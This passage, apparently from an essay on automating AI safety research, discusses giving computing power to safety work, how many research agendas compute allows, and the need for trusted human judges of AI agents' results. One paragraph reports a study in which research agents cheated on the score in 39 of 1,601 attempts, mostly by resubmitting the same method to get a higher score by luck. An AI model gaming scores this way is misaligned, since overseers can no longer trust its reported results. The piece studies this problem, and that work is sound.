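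Suppose customers can give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive over the 18 months. Spending the freed computing power on safety, with more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both starting risks are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts.

The model treats safety knowledge as one stock that grows with safety's share of computing power. It can therefore help a company decide how much computing power to give safety, but not whether to divide it between two agendas or fifty. Gan favours giving safety more computing power early because knowledge gained early reduces the risk in every later month. Starting early also leaves more time to try a different agenda if one fails. But later agents will probably be better researchers, and in the model the company's computing power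 doubles every six months, so the same share would allow more experiments later.

The number of agendas a company can pursue also depends on how much computing power each experiment needs. At 30 minutes on one GPU, as in Chen and colleagues' study, 1,000 GPU-hours are enough for 2,000 training runs. If an experiment needs eight GPUs for three days, they are enough for only one. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Computing power could therefore severely limit how many agendas with large experiments a company can pursue, but hardly limit the number of theoretical ones.

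### Who can judge the results

Labour is already cheap on problems that have a good score for judging methods. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. Paying a person for two hours to check one method properly would cost $300, nearly fifty times as much as producing it.

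If people trust the score, they need to check only the few best methods, but without a trusted score they can't tell which methods those are. Even with a trusted score, they have to watch for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had just resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck, and none of them became a method the researchers reported.

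AI reviewers could do some of this work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether they would recognise a good one. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. For agendas without an agreed score, the scarce resource is likely to be people who can be trusted to judge the results. More computing power won't produce such people, and becoming one may take years of work on the agenda. This is a reason to keep some people on small theoretical agendas even if agents eventually do most of the research. If everyone who understands the learning-theoretic agenda leaves, for example, there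 may be nobody who can tell whether an automated researcher has made progress on it.
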